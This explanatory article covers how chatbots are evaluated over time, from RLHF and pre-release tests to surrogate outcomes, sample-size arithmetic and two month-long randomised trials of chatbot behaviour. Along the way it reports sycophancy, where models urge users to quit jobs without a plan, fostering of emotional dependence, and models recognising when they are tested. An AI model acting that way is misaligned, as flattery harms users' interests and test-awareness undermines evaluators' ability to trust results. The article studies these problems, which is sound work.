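# Delayed-outcome and longitudinal evaluation of deployed language models

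## What short evaluations measure and how costs arrive later

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people's messages. Developers test chatbots heavily before release, mostly with short evaluations, which are tests that give a result during the interaction or right after it. A delayed outcome is an effect of using a chatbot that people can observe only days, months or years later, such as a debt, a faded skill or a better job. Researchers look for delayed outcomes largely through longitudinal studies, which measure the same people or systems repeatedly over time.

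Many people ask chatbots for guidance on decisions such as whether to leave a job. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers, or nearly 10,000 conversations in the sample alone. Anthropic's software could classify what people asked and how Claude replied, but the transcripts could not show who later resigned or how the resignation turned out.

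### How early ratings shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a base model already trained on text and trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model responds to prompts, a scoring procedure rates the responses, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The scores, called reward signals, cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI combines these signals, and the weight it gives each one shapes the final model.

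In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from the judgements of raters, who compare candidate answers and pick the better one. Since nobody can rate the millions of answers that training produces, developers usually train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions as the reward.

Suppose a model generates two candidate replies to the job question. One agrees that the user deserves better and offers to draft the resignation letter. The other asks how many months of savings the user has and whether they have another offer in hand. If raters prefer the first, training makes similar replies more common for every later user. If some of those users resign and run out of money, the score does not change, because nobody updates it with those outcomes.

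Even careful raters can judge only what is on the screen. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that people often give feedback before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or met its consequences. Over two weeks, the team collected immediate ratings from eight people right after an interaction, and hindsight ratings from the same people once the consequences were clear. When participants revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it. Eight people are far too few to establish how large the gap between immediate and hindsight ratings is in general, but the study shows that researchers can record it.

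Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that preference ratings work well when success is visible at once, as with a clear explanation or a program that runs. They think the ratings work less well for questions about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that serves the user later. In these areas, training on early approval can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Anthropic's examples of sycophancy include a chatbot telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations.

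### What developers check before release

A candidate model goes through a series of checks. OpenAI described its checks in May 2025, after withdrawing an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o that had passed most of them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, in mathematics, coding or conversation for example, with a rule for scoring the answers. Software can score them seconds after the model responds, without a user present. OpenAI treats these scores as a stand-in for usefulness, an assumption that *MemUse* (2026) tested for chatbots that remember earlier conversations. Giving the model more memory sharply raised its accuracy on questions about past sessions, but users' satisfaction barely changed, with every version's average within 0.06 standard deviations of the simplest version's. A gain in benchmark scores may therefore not appear in user satisfaction, even when both are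 measured early.

People judge models through preference ratings, which take seconds or minutes, and through expert trials. OpenAI's specialists spend considerable time talking to each new model to get a sense of how it behaves, a practice the company informally calls "vibe checks". An expert may notice that a model has become too eager to please. But the expert is not making a real decision, such as whether to resign from a job, and judges the conversation just after it ends.

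Safety tests look for replies that break the developer's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports results on conversations that the company chose because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave, is deliberately harder still. Some safety tests concern harms that build up slowly, but they too examine text. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance that checks whether a reply encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, but does not follow users to see whether attachment grows. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on single requests and on conversations of several turns, so each test covered at most one conversation.

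The last short evaluation is the small A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Companies can also measure retention, the share of users who come back to a product within a day, a week or a month. (Survey researchers use the same word for the share of participants who stay in a study.) Retention measures what users do after the conversation ends, but it is ambiguous. The person with the job question may return because the advice was good, or because they are now unemployed and have more free time.

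In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) try to make pre-release testing more realistic. They argue that the usual tests cover too few situations and use prompts that differ from real ones, and that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. They instead take real conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader labels these replies to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release. When the real rate later changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests on hard prompts in the same categories. However, because the grader labels only the next reply, even a perfect forecast would show how often the model gives reckless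 advice about resigning, but not how many people take it.

### Three ways a cost can arrive late

The consequences of a chatbot's advice may take time to happen. Someone who quits a job on that advice may serve a notice period and live on savings for months before learning whether work is as easy to find as the chatbot suggested. Such costs begin with reliance, which means acting on a model's output, or handing it work or decisions, whether or not this is justified. Reliance on personal advice is common. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners, 6,474 British adults talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, the self-reported rate of acting on advice about work was 61.4%, according to a Japanese-language summary, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026). Some people regret acting on such advice. The French article *ChatGPT m'a convaincue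 de démissionner. J'aurais préféré ne pas l'écouter* (2026) describes a woman who resigned after maternity leave at ChatGPT's urging and wished she had not listened. A larger test would not reveal such a cost earlier, because the cost does not yet exist on the day of the conversation.

Other effects build with repeated use. The person who asked about the job may next ask how to word each email to the manager, then how to handle each quarrel at home. No single reply does harm, but the habit may erode the user's skill or confidence in making decisions. Anderson and colleagues describe such harm as the sum of repeated small nudges to beliefs and habits. The habit may also turn into emotional dependence, in which the user feels a need for the chatbot and distress when it is unavailable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson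 and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and by comparing people who talked to a model for four weeks with others who talked to one only once. Such a design needs repeated conversations, because records of first conversations, however many, contain no information about later ones.

The third route is rarity. The harm may follow within minutes, but it affects so few people that a test of ordinary size will probably not contain a case. Most people who ask about leaving a job are just unhappy at work, but a very few are in a psychiatric crisis, and an enthusiastic reply could seriously harm them. If each conversation carries a probability *p* of such harm, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of catching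 a case, while a service that handles 100 million such conversations would produce about 100 cases on average.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in use. They try to close the gap by extrapolating. Sampling many answers to the same prompt shows how likely it is to produce a bad one, even if most answers are fine, and the riskiest prompts in a small set indicate how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. From 900 prompts they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, and it predicts what the model will write, not its effect on the reader. Forecasts from replayed conversations can also be far off. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7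 cases per 100,000 of one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but found 35.2 after release. Harms that testing misses show up as incidents, which are events in which the use or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

### The job question after a minute, a week, a month and a year

| Time since the conversation | What a measurement can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | Whether the user liked the reply; whether the reply broke a rule or ignored the user's savings | Whether the user will act on it |
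| One week | A resignation, or a decision to stay; second thoughts; a return to the chatbot | Whether the job search succeeds; whether relief lasts |
| One month | Lost income, early changes in mood, a growing habit of asking the chatbot | Long unemployment; gains that need time to appear |
| One year | A new job or none, pay, health, settled regret or satisfaction | What would have happened without the advice; the fate of people who stopped answering |

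Waiting longer reveals more of the outcome but makes its cause harder to establish, because over a year the person may also have moved house, fallen ill or lived through a recession. The usual remedy is a randomised trial, which assigns participants to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. The control group goes without the treatment under study or receives a standard alternative. For the job question, one group might consult a chatbot while the control group reads an ordinary careers guide. An A/B test that assigns users by chance is also a randomised trial, though it usually stops early.

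The economist Steven Levitt ran a trial on the decision itself, with a coin in place of a chatbot. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, invited people who could not make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on a website, and surveyed them two and six months later. Whether to quit a job accounted for 2,186 tosses. Simply comparing people who made a change with people who did not would have misled him, since across all the decisions those who changed were younger, poorer and less often married. The coin made the two groups alike on average before the decision. Heads raised the share who quit by only six or seven percentage points, so Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the groups by the difference in how many had quit:

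effect of quitting = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who quit after heads − share who quit after tails)

The calculation assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision. At two months, the estimated gain from making a change was 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 1.8, which is indistinguishable from no effect. At six months, it was 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under one point to nearly ten. The estimates apply only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, and many of Levitt's volunteers followed his *Freakonomics* media. Even so, a study that ended at two months would have missed a benefit. A chatbot's advice to such people to stay put may seem prudent after a minute but still leave them less happy months later.

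Methods for measuring late effects must detect gains as well as losses, and a gain can be a decline that was prevented. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of a well-being chatbot for college students, designed to detect both improvement and protection against decline. Detecting protection requires a control group, because a student whose mood stays level through a hard term appears not to have benefited until researchers compare them with students in the control group whose mood fell.

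Long studies also lose participants before the last measurement. This attrition biases the results if the people who leave differ from those who stay. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants finished. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with artificial characters, and about a year later only 439 of them, or 37.1%, answered again. The researchers corrected statistically for selective dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about why people left. If the people most hurt by resigning are also the least likely to answer a survey, advice to resign will look better after a year than it was.

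The model may also change before a delayed outcome can be observed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a year-long study of its job advice would have covered several versions of the model. This is one reason researchers look for a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that can replace a later one that is slow or expensive to make.

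## When an early measurement can stand in for a later outcome

Medical researchers have relied on surrogate outcomes for decades. Measuring survival in a cancer trial may take many years, so researchers often measure whether tumours shrink and infer that patients will live longer. Evaluators of a chatbot make the same kind of inference when they use users' satisfaction after a week to predict how those users will be doing a year later. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which such an inference is valid, but these are strict, and a new model can violate them even when its early scores look excellent.

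### Prentice's condition

The biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the classic conditions in 1989. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* gives them as four requirements. The treatment must affect the late outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate and the late outcome must be related. The fourth is the hardest to meet: among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment must tell researchers nothing more about the late outcome. In symbols:

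Y ⊥ W | S

Here W is the treatment (the old or the new version of a model), S is the surrogate and Y is the late outcome. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

Suppose S is satisfaction on a ten-point scale and Y is well-being a year later. If the condition holds, then among users who gave a seven, those who had the new version will have the same average Y as those who had the old one. If their average is lower, the new version has affected them in some way that is not reflected in their satisfaction scores.

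A correlation between surrogate and outcome meets only the third requirement. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a typical example from a coding assistant. Developers whose prompts had a more positive tone over four weeks were more likely to return in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. Even a correlation of 0.9 would not show that improving developers' mood would also bring them back. An easy project may make a developer both cheerful and likely to return, in which case a friendlier assistant could improve the developer's tone without affecting whether they return.

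Whether a marker meets Prentice's condition also depends on the treatment. A marker may meet it for one drug but not for another. Similarly, a satisfaction score may meet it for updates that improve accuracy but not for an update that changes the model's personality. A guideline for medical trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that they require the remaining effect to be exactly zero, while a trial can show only that it is probably small.

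### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve the surrogate, the surrogate can go with better outcomes, and the treatment can still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises satisfaction by 1 point, and each point of satisfaction goes with 0.5 points of later well-being. The new version also lowers well-being directly by 0.8 points, perhaps because users see less of their friends. Then:

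total effect = (1 × 0.5) − 0.8 = −0.3

A company that looked only at satisfaction would predict a gain of 0.5. Checking its records might not reveal the mistake, because within each version the more satisfied users do fare better later. The company would see the loss only by comparing equally satisfied users of the two versions, among whom the new version's users score 0.8 points lower. That comparison requires the late measurement that satisfaction was meant to replace.

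*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts the best-known medical case of a misleading early measurement. Doctors knew that patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease. A drug reduced the irregular beats and won approval on that evidence, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

How much a direct effect undermines the surrogate depends on whether the effect grows with the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes this point about cancer drugs with toxic side effects. If the chatbot's direct harm stays at 0.8 however pleasing its replies are, a version that raised satisfaction by 2 points would raise well-being by 0.2 overall. But if flattery produces both, each further point of satisfaction may add another 0.8 of harm, in which case the same version would lower well-being by 0.6.

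Hidden common causes of the early measurement and the later outcome can mislead even when the treatment has no direct effect on the later outcome. If people with secure jobs are both easier to please and better off a year later, part of the 0.5 link between satisfaction and the later outcome reflects their jobs. Raising satisfaction by one point might improve the later outcome by only 0.1. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that surrogates with such common causes can exaggerate long-term benefits, and that a change may raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention.

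### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely accounts for a treatment's whole effect on a later outcome, but several together might. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine them into a single prediction of that outcome.

1. Researchers find older data on people whose early measurements and late outcomes are both on record, and estimate the link between them. Suppose well-being after a year rises by 0.5 for each point of satisfaction and by 0.2 for each weekly hour spent with friends.
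2. They run a new randomised trial of two model versions and record satisfaction and hours with friends after a few weeks. They put each participant's figures into the equation from step 1 to predict that person's well-being after a year. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. They compare the average prediction in the two arms of the trial.

With a linear equation, steps 2 and 3 amount to multiplying the trial's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's link to the late outcome, then adding the products. If the new version raises satisfaction by 1 point and reduces users' time with friends by four hours a week, the estimate is (1 × 0.5) + (−4 × 0.2) = −0.3. The estimate includes the harm that measuring satisfaction alone would have missed, but only because someone thought to measure time with friends.

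The method makes three assumptions. First, no hidden factor influences both who receives the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment guarantees this. Second, the early measurements together satisfy Prentice's condition. Third, the link between early and late measurements is the same in the old data as in the new trial, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers cannot test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because the old one does not record the treatment and the new one does not yet contain the late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with unmeasured common causes.

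Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years after a randomised trial in the late 1980s. In Riverside, where 4,405 people were in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The team tried to estimate this effect from early data without using that result, and used 13,725 people in three other places to estimate the link between early data and nine-year employment. The index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with the first quarter's data and 6.1 points with six quarters. Assuming that the average effect of the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefit was large at first and then shrank.

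The method saved more than seven years of waiting, but the setting was favourable because the early measurements included employment itself, which is much closer to later employment than satisfaction with a chatbot is to later well-being. The comparability assumption also failed a statistical test at six quarters, although the discrepancy was only about one percentage point. When the team dropped Prentice's condition, they could conclude from the same data only that the effect was between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, but no comparable library exists for chatbots.

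### How a new model breaks the link

When advertisements are informative, clicks predict purchases because people who click are often interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement attracts many clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an equation fitted to informative advertisements will overestimate its sales. Athey and colleagues suggest also measuring time spent on the seller's website, which clickbait is less likely to raise. User satisfaction with a chatbot can mislead in a similar way. An equation fitted when users were satisfied because answers were accurate will overrate a model that satisfies them by agreeing with everything.

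A surrogate can also stop predicting the later outcome when companies target it directly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience that experts from 15 online platforms and four universities have had with short experiments. One participant described a platform where past experiments linked activity on day 7 to activity on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without giving anyone a reason to stay until day 60. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments similar to those used to establish it.

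In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) wanted to predict the results of a chatbot's seven-day A/B tests before exposing any users to a new model. They trained a classifier on past conversations to estimate whether a user would return within six hours, and applied it to each model's replies in 4,832 fixed test cases. In one batch of experiments, the classifier's raw score predicted the wrong direction in all 22 comparisons between models from different capability tiers.

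The team had already settled on a formula that combined the score with other information, including the model's tier, and the formula got all 22 right. In the next eight experiments, the formula never predicted the wrong direction in 113 comparisons, while the raw score did so 31 times. However, the team could not show that the formula was better than the raw score at comparing models of the same tier. Meta could find and correct the reversal because it could measure the true outcome after a week. If the outcome had been well-being after a year, the company might have released several more models before learning that the score predicted the wrong direction. Engagement is also a commercial target, and the study did not test whether higher engagement was good for users.

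Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking the link afresh for every model. Many developers use a language model to grade replies because it is cheap. The proposed method collects a more expensive, trusted label for a small share of cases, uses these labels to correct the cheap grades, and tests whether the correction still holds for each new system. With trusted labels for 5% of cases, it ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. It also flagged a deliberately adversarial system whose grades no longer fitted the correction. Without correction, the confidence intervals around the cheap grades never contained the true value. However, the trusted labels were grades of replies to stored prompts, not records of what later happened to users. The same check would work for year-long outcomes, but the small sample of trusted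 labels would take a year to collect.

Some companies want to use language models to simulate users in A/B tests. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the simulated reactions must then stand in for people's early reactions, which must in turn stand in for the later outcome. An error in either step can make the result wrong. Hindsight simulation, in which a model predicts the consequences of an answer before anyone rates the answer, likewise depends on how accurate those predictions are.

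Experience from other online services gives some reason to think that early measurements can stand in for later outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that early and late effects usually have the same sign. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that in 95% of the Netflix experiments it examined, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. An early measurement of the same metric, such as daily use in the first week, is often among the best predictors of its later value.

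But the reversals that participants did report often involved the quality of content. Facebook once left a random group of users with weaker filters against clickbait and similar material. After a month, these users were more active than others on most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A flattering chatbot is more like these cases than like a new button on a website. The reassuring figures also come from a selected group of experiments, since companies tend to end tests early when the effects are very large, and the late outcomes are mostly business measures such as use and revenue. These figures show that first-week activity often predicts later activity, but predicting whether users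 are better off is much harder.

Even two measures of user activity can give different results for the same change to a chatbot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a live test of a model tuned on signals from users' behaviour. The share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while total active minutes per user did not change. Whether a company saw a gain would therefore depend on which measure it used as a surrogate, and these data do not show which one better predicts a benefit to users.

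### Novelty effects and user learning

An early effect can also mislead because people have not yet adjusted to the product. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) distinguish two patterns at Microsoft. In a novelty effect, people try a feature because it is new and then lose interest. In a primacy effect, engagement grows as people get used to the feature. Chatbots can produce novelty effects too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking model improved people's mood at first, but the effect faded over repeated sessions.

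Google worked out how to measure such adjustment in its search advertising. In a short A/B test, showing more advertisements may appear to earn more money, but users who see many poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore them. Running the test for longer does not isolate this learning, because seasons and other changes to the system also alter the difference between the groups, often by more than the learning does. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate it.

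The simpler method adds a period after the test in which both groups see the same advertisements. If the group that previously saw more advertisements still clicks less, its earlier experience must have changed its behaviour. This method gives no result until the treatment has ended, which may take months. Google therefore added a second group, drawn afresh every day from users who normally see the standard version, and showed it the new version for that day only. Both this group and the long-term group see the new version each day, but only the long-term group has prior experience of it, so the difference between them measures how much users have learned so far.

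Willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. A typical study took about three months. Partly because of these findings, Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years, with good results for users and the business. The same design would suit a chatbot. Two groups could use different versions for two months and then receive the same model, and researchers could see whether one group had become less inclined to check the model's answers.

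Users of a chatbot can also adjust by changing what they ask, which advertising experiments hardly had to consider. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives a worked example with 100 users for each of two models. Both models write a usable routine email 90% of the time. On difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine emails are also more often excellent, and an excellent email encourages the user to try a difficult one next. In the second round, the old model receives 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, while the new one receives 10 routine and 80 difficult requests:

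old model: (80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) ÷ 90 = 83.3%

new model: (10 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7) ÷ 90 = 72.2%

The new model is at least as good at both tasks, yet it loses the A/B test because users trust it with harder work. A short test can also miss a real improvement if users have learned that the old model fails at some task and don't try that task with the new one for weeks. Discarding the first days of data, a common remedy for novelty effects, would make the comparison in Li's example worse, because the two groups' requests match only at the beginning. Reporting success separately for routine and difficult requests would show what had happened.

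### How many people a late measurement needs

When no surrogate is good enough, researchers have to measure the late outcome directly, and the number of people they need depends mainly on the size of the effect. Let *d* be the difference between two arms in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each arm needs:

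n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the chance of detecting a real effect. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Suppose that, in the surrogate paradox example, satisfaction and well-being both have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 1-point gain in satisfaction is then half a standard deviation, and 64 people per arm are enough to detect it. The 0.3-point loss in well-being is only 0.15 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 710 people per arm. A small study could easily detect the early gain and miss the later loss, even if it measured both.

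Researchers must recruit even more people to allow for attrition, because they have to divide the required sample size by the share of participants who stay. The table uses retention rates of 89%, from the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, and 37.1%, from the year-long Character.AI survey.

| Effect in standard deviations | People per arm at the last measurement | To recruit if 89% stay | To recruit if 37.1% stay |
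|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 450 | 1,080 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 4,310 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 7,190 | 17,250 |

Recruiting more people makes up for lost precision but does not remove the bias from attrition. Adaptive users also add noise. In a simplified model of long conversations, Li shows that if each round passes on half of any random disturbance to the next, through the user's prompt and the model's reply, the variance of the average result is four times as large, so detecting the same effect takes four times as many users.

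If a rare harm affects each user with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of the 3,000 users in a study is harmed, researchers can exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher with 95% confidence. To exclude a rate of one in a million, they need three million users. The study must follow every user for as long as the harm takes to appear. If 300 of the 3,000 drop out, the remaining 2,700 can exclude only a rate of about 1 in 900 or higher, and only among people who stay.

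The rule applies when the study finds no cases. But any large study will include some psychiatric crises and job losses, because these also happen to people who never use a chatbot. Researchers therefore need a control group to tell whether the chatbot adds to them. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 24,000 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million takes about 24 million.

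## Month-long trials that vary how a chatbot behaves

Loneliness and attachment to a chatbot are far more common than psychiatric crises, so a trial with one or two thousand participants has a fair chance of detecting a change in either. Two teams have run trials of about this size. Each randomly assigned adults to different versions of a chatbot and asked them to talk to it for four weeks. Neither trial had a group without a chatbot, so both compare the effects of different chatbot behaviors.

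### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. According to the MIT Media Lab, the researchers pre-registered the trial, filing their plan before they had results. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), covers both the trial and an analysis of ChatGPT logs.

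Some participants typed to the chatbot, some spoke with a version that had a neutral voice, and others spoke with a more emotionally expressive version, the "engaging voice". Within each mode, some people could talk about anything, while others received a personal or an impersonal topic each day. The three modes and three conversation types made nine conditions of about 109 people each. Each participant's results counted in two comparisons, one between modes and one between conversation types.

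The team measured four outcomes by questionnaire. They measured loneliness with an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, with each item scored from 1 to 4. Participants reported their contact with real people on the six-item Lubben scale, which covers how many relatives and friends a person sees or can turn to. The team adapted the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale, which comes from research on relationships between people, to measure emotional dependence on the chatbot. They used the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale to measure use that participants found hard to control or that interfered with their lives.

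### How the conclusion changed

In March 2025, the team reported that people who spoke with the chatbot seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence.

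Fang and colleagues revised their conclusion in October 2025, in a new version of the paper titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They now found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes, although the conditions had changed how people and the chatbot talked.

Personal conversations came closest to an effect. They went with lower problematic use and with slightly lower dependence, where the estimated coefficient was −0.09 and the p-value 0.05. If personal topics made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. But the team had many chances to find such a gap. Comparing two voices with text and two kinds of topic with open conversation, on four outcomes, gives 16 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no condition had any effect, the chance of at least one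 result at the 5% level would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

The March findings about heavy users had another weakness: the researchers assigned the mode at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Comparing heavy users across conditions therefore loses the balance that random assignment created. For example, the engaging voice might draw lonely people into long conversations, while text might attract people with a lot of work to finish. Heavy users of the voice would then be lonelier than heavy users of text, even if neither mode had changed anyone's loneliness.

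In June 2026, OpenAI's web page on the research still gave the older conclusion that voice modes were associated with better well-being when people used them briefly and with worse outcomes after prolonged daily use.

The revision does not rule out small effects of mode and topic. With about 327 people per mode, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, by the formula *n* = 16 ÷ *d*². The team also adjusted for each person's starting score, which makes the comparison more sensitive. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, for example, the detectable difference falls to about 0.13. The trial could easily have missed anything much smaller.

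### Why heavier use went with worse outcomes

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had, and this finding remained after the revision. Those who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it also tended to have higher dependence and problematic use.

Although the trial was randomised, the link between time spent talking to ChatGPT and loneliness is only a correlation, because participants were not assigned an amount of time to talk. Long conversations may make people lonelier, but people who are already lonely may also talk for longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly rules out the second explanation, because a short questionnaire measures loneliness imprecisely and two people with the same score may not be equally lonely. Circumstances also change during the month. A participant whose relationship ends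 in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and be lonelier in the fourth week, without either change causing the other.

Cathy Mengying Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to Rachel Metz's Bloomberg article *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* (2025). To test whether more use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, for instance by asking one group to talk to it for five minutes a day and another for an hour.

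Even the heavy users in this trial spent little time with the chatbot by outside standards. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the most active person averaged less than 28. The correlation therefore comes from differences of a few minutes a day and is a poor guide to people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, which limits what it can show about chatbots in general. In March the team reported that participants were, on average, less lonely at the end than at the start. The chatbot may have helped, but people may also have volunteered when they felt unusually lonely and then returned to their normal level, or they may have enjoyed taking part. A group that filled in the same questionnaires without using a chatbot would have shown how much loneliness falls anyway.

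The same gap limits what can be concluded from the negative result. If all nine versions of ChatGPT had reduced contact with friends by the same amount, comparing them would have shown no difference. The lack of a difference between versions therefore doesn't establish whether the chatbot helps users, harms them or does neither.

### Setting a dose of warmth

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the second trial, which Kirk and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in February 2026. They wanted to vary one trait, relationship-seeking, in small steps, much as a drug trial varies a dose. They use the term for behaviour such as joking, expressing simulated emotions, claiming to have lived through things, and signalling investment in the relationship with the user.

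The obvious way to vary such a trait is to write instructions, such as "be warm", but instructions are coarse and users can talk the model out of them. The team used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model is running:

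new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual. With λ at 1, the researchers add one copy of the vector and the replies become much more personal. With λ at −1, they subtract one copy and the replies become cold and formal.

To find the vector *v*, the team had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the others less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download. They applied the vector at the 31st layer because it worked best in the middle layers.

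Before the main trial, the team tested the steering strength, λ, in a study with 297 people. Participants perceived steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and the replies stayed coherent. The researchers also simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example to act more like a tool. These requests moved models that relied on written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but moved the steered model by less than 0.25. However, the team ran this check at λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than the main trial used.

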